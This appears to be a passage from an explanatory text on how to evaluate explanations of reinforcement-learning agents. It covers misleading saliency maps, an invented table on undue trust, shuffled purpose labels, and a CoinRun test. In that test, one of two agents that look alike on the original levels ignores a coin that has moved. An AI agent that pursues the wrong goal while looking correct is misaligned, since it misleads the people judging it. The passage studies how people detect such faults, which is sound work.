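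Their pilot studies also show how a saliency map can mislead. Some participants thought an agent was good because its map highlighted many areas, which they took to mean it was considering more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned which information mattered.

To measure undue trust, a study has to include decisions that the agent gets wrong and let people reject them. Suppose that an agent makes 70 good decisions and 30 bad ones:

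| Explanation | Good decisions accepted | Bad decisions accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71 of 100 |
| Convincing | 66 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 72 of 100 |

In this invented example, the explanation slightly raises people's overall accuracy but also leads them to accept many more bad decisions. If those decisions are dangerous, the explanation does harm, even though it would look like a small success in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

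Ehsan and colleagues planned in 2017 to add more and more errors to their generated reasons and see when people's confidence dropped. The same idea would work for A2CR: one group could see Mario's actions with the real purpose labels, and another could see them with the labels shuffled. If both groups were equally satisfied and confident, researchers could not use those ratings to judge whether the labels are correct.

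The two CoinRun agents would make a good test of fault detection because they look alike on the original levels. Participants could watch both agents on those levels, with or without explanations, and then say which one will ignore a coin that has moved. Participants who guessed would be right half the time. If both agents came with the label "to get the coin", people might feel more confident but still do no better than guessing.
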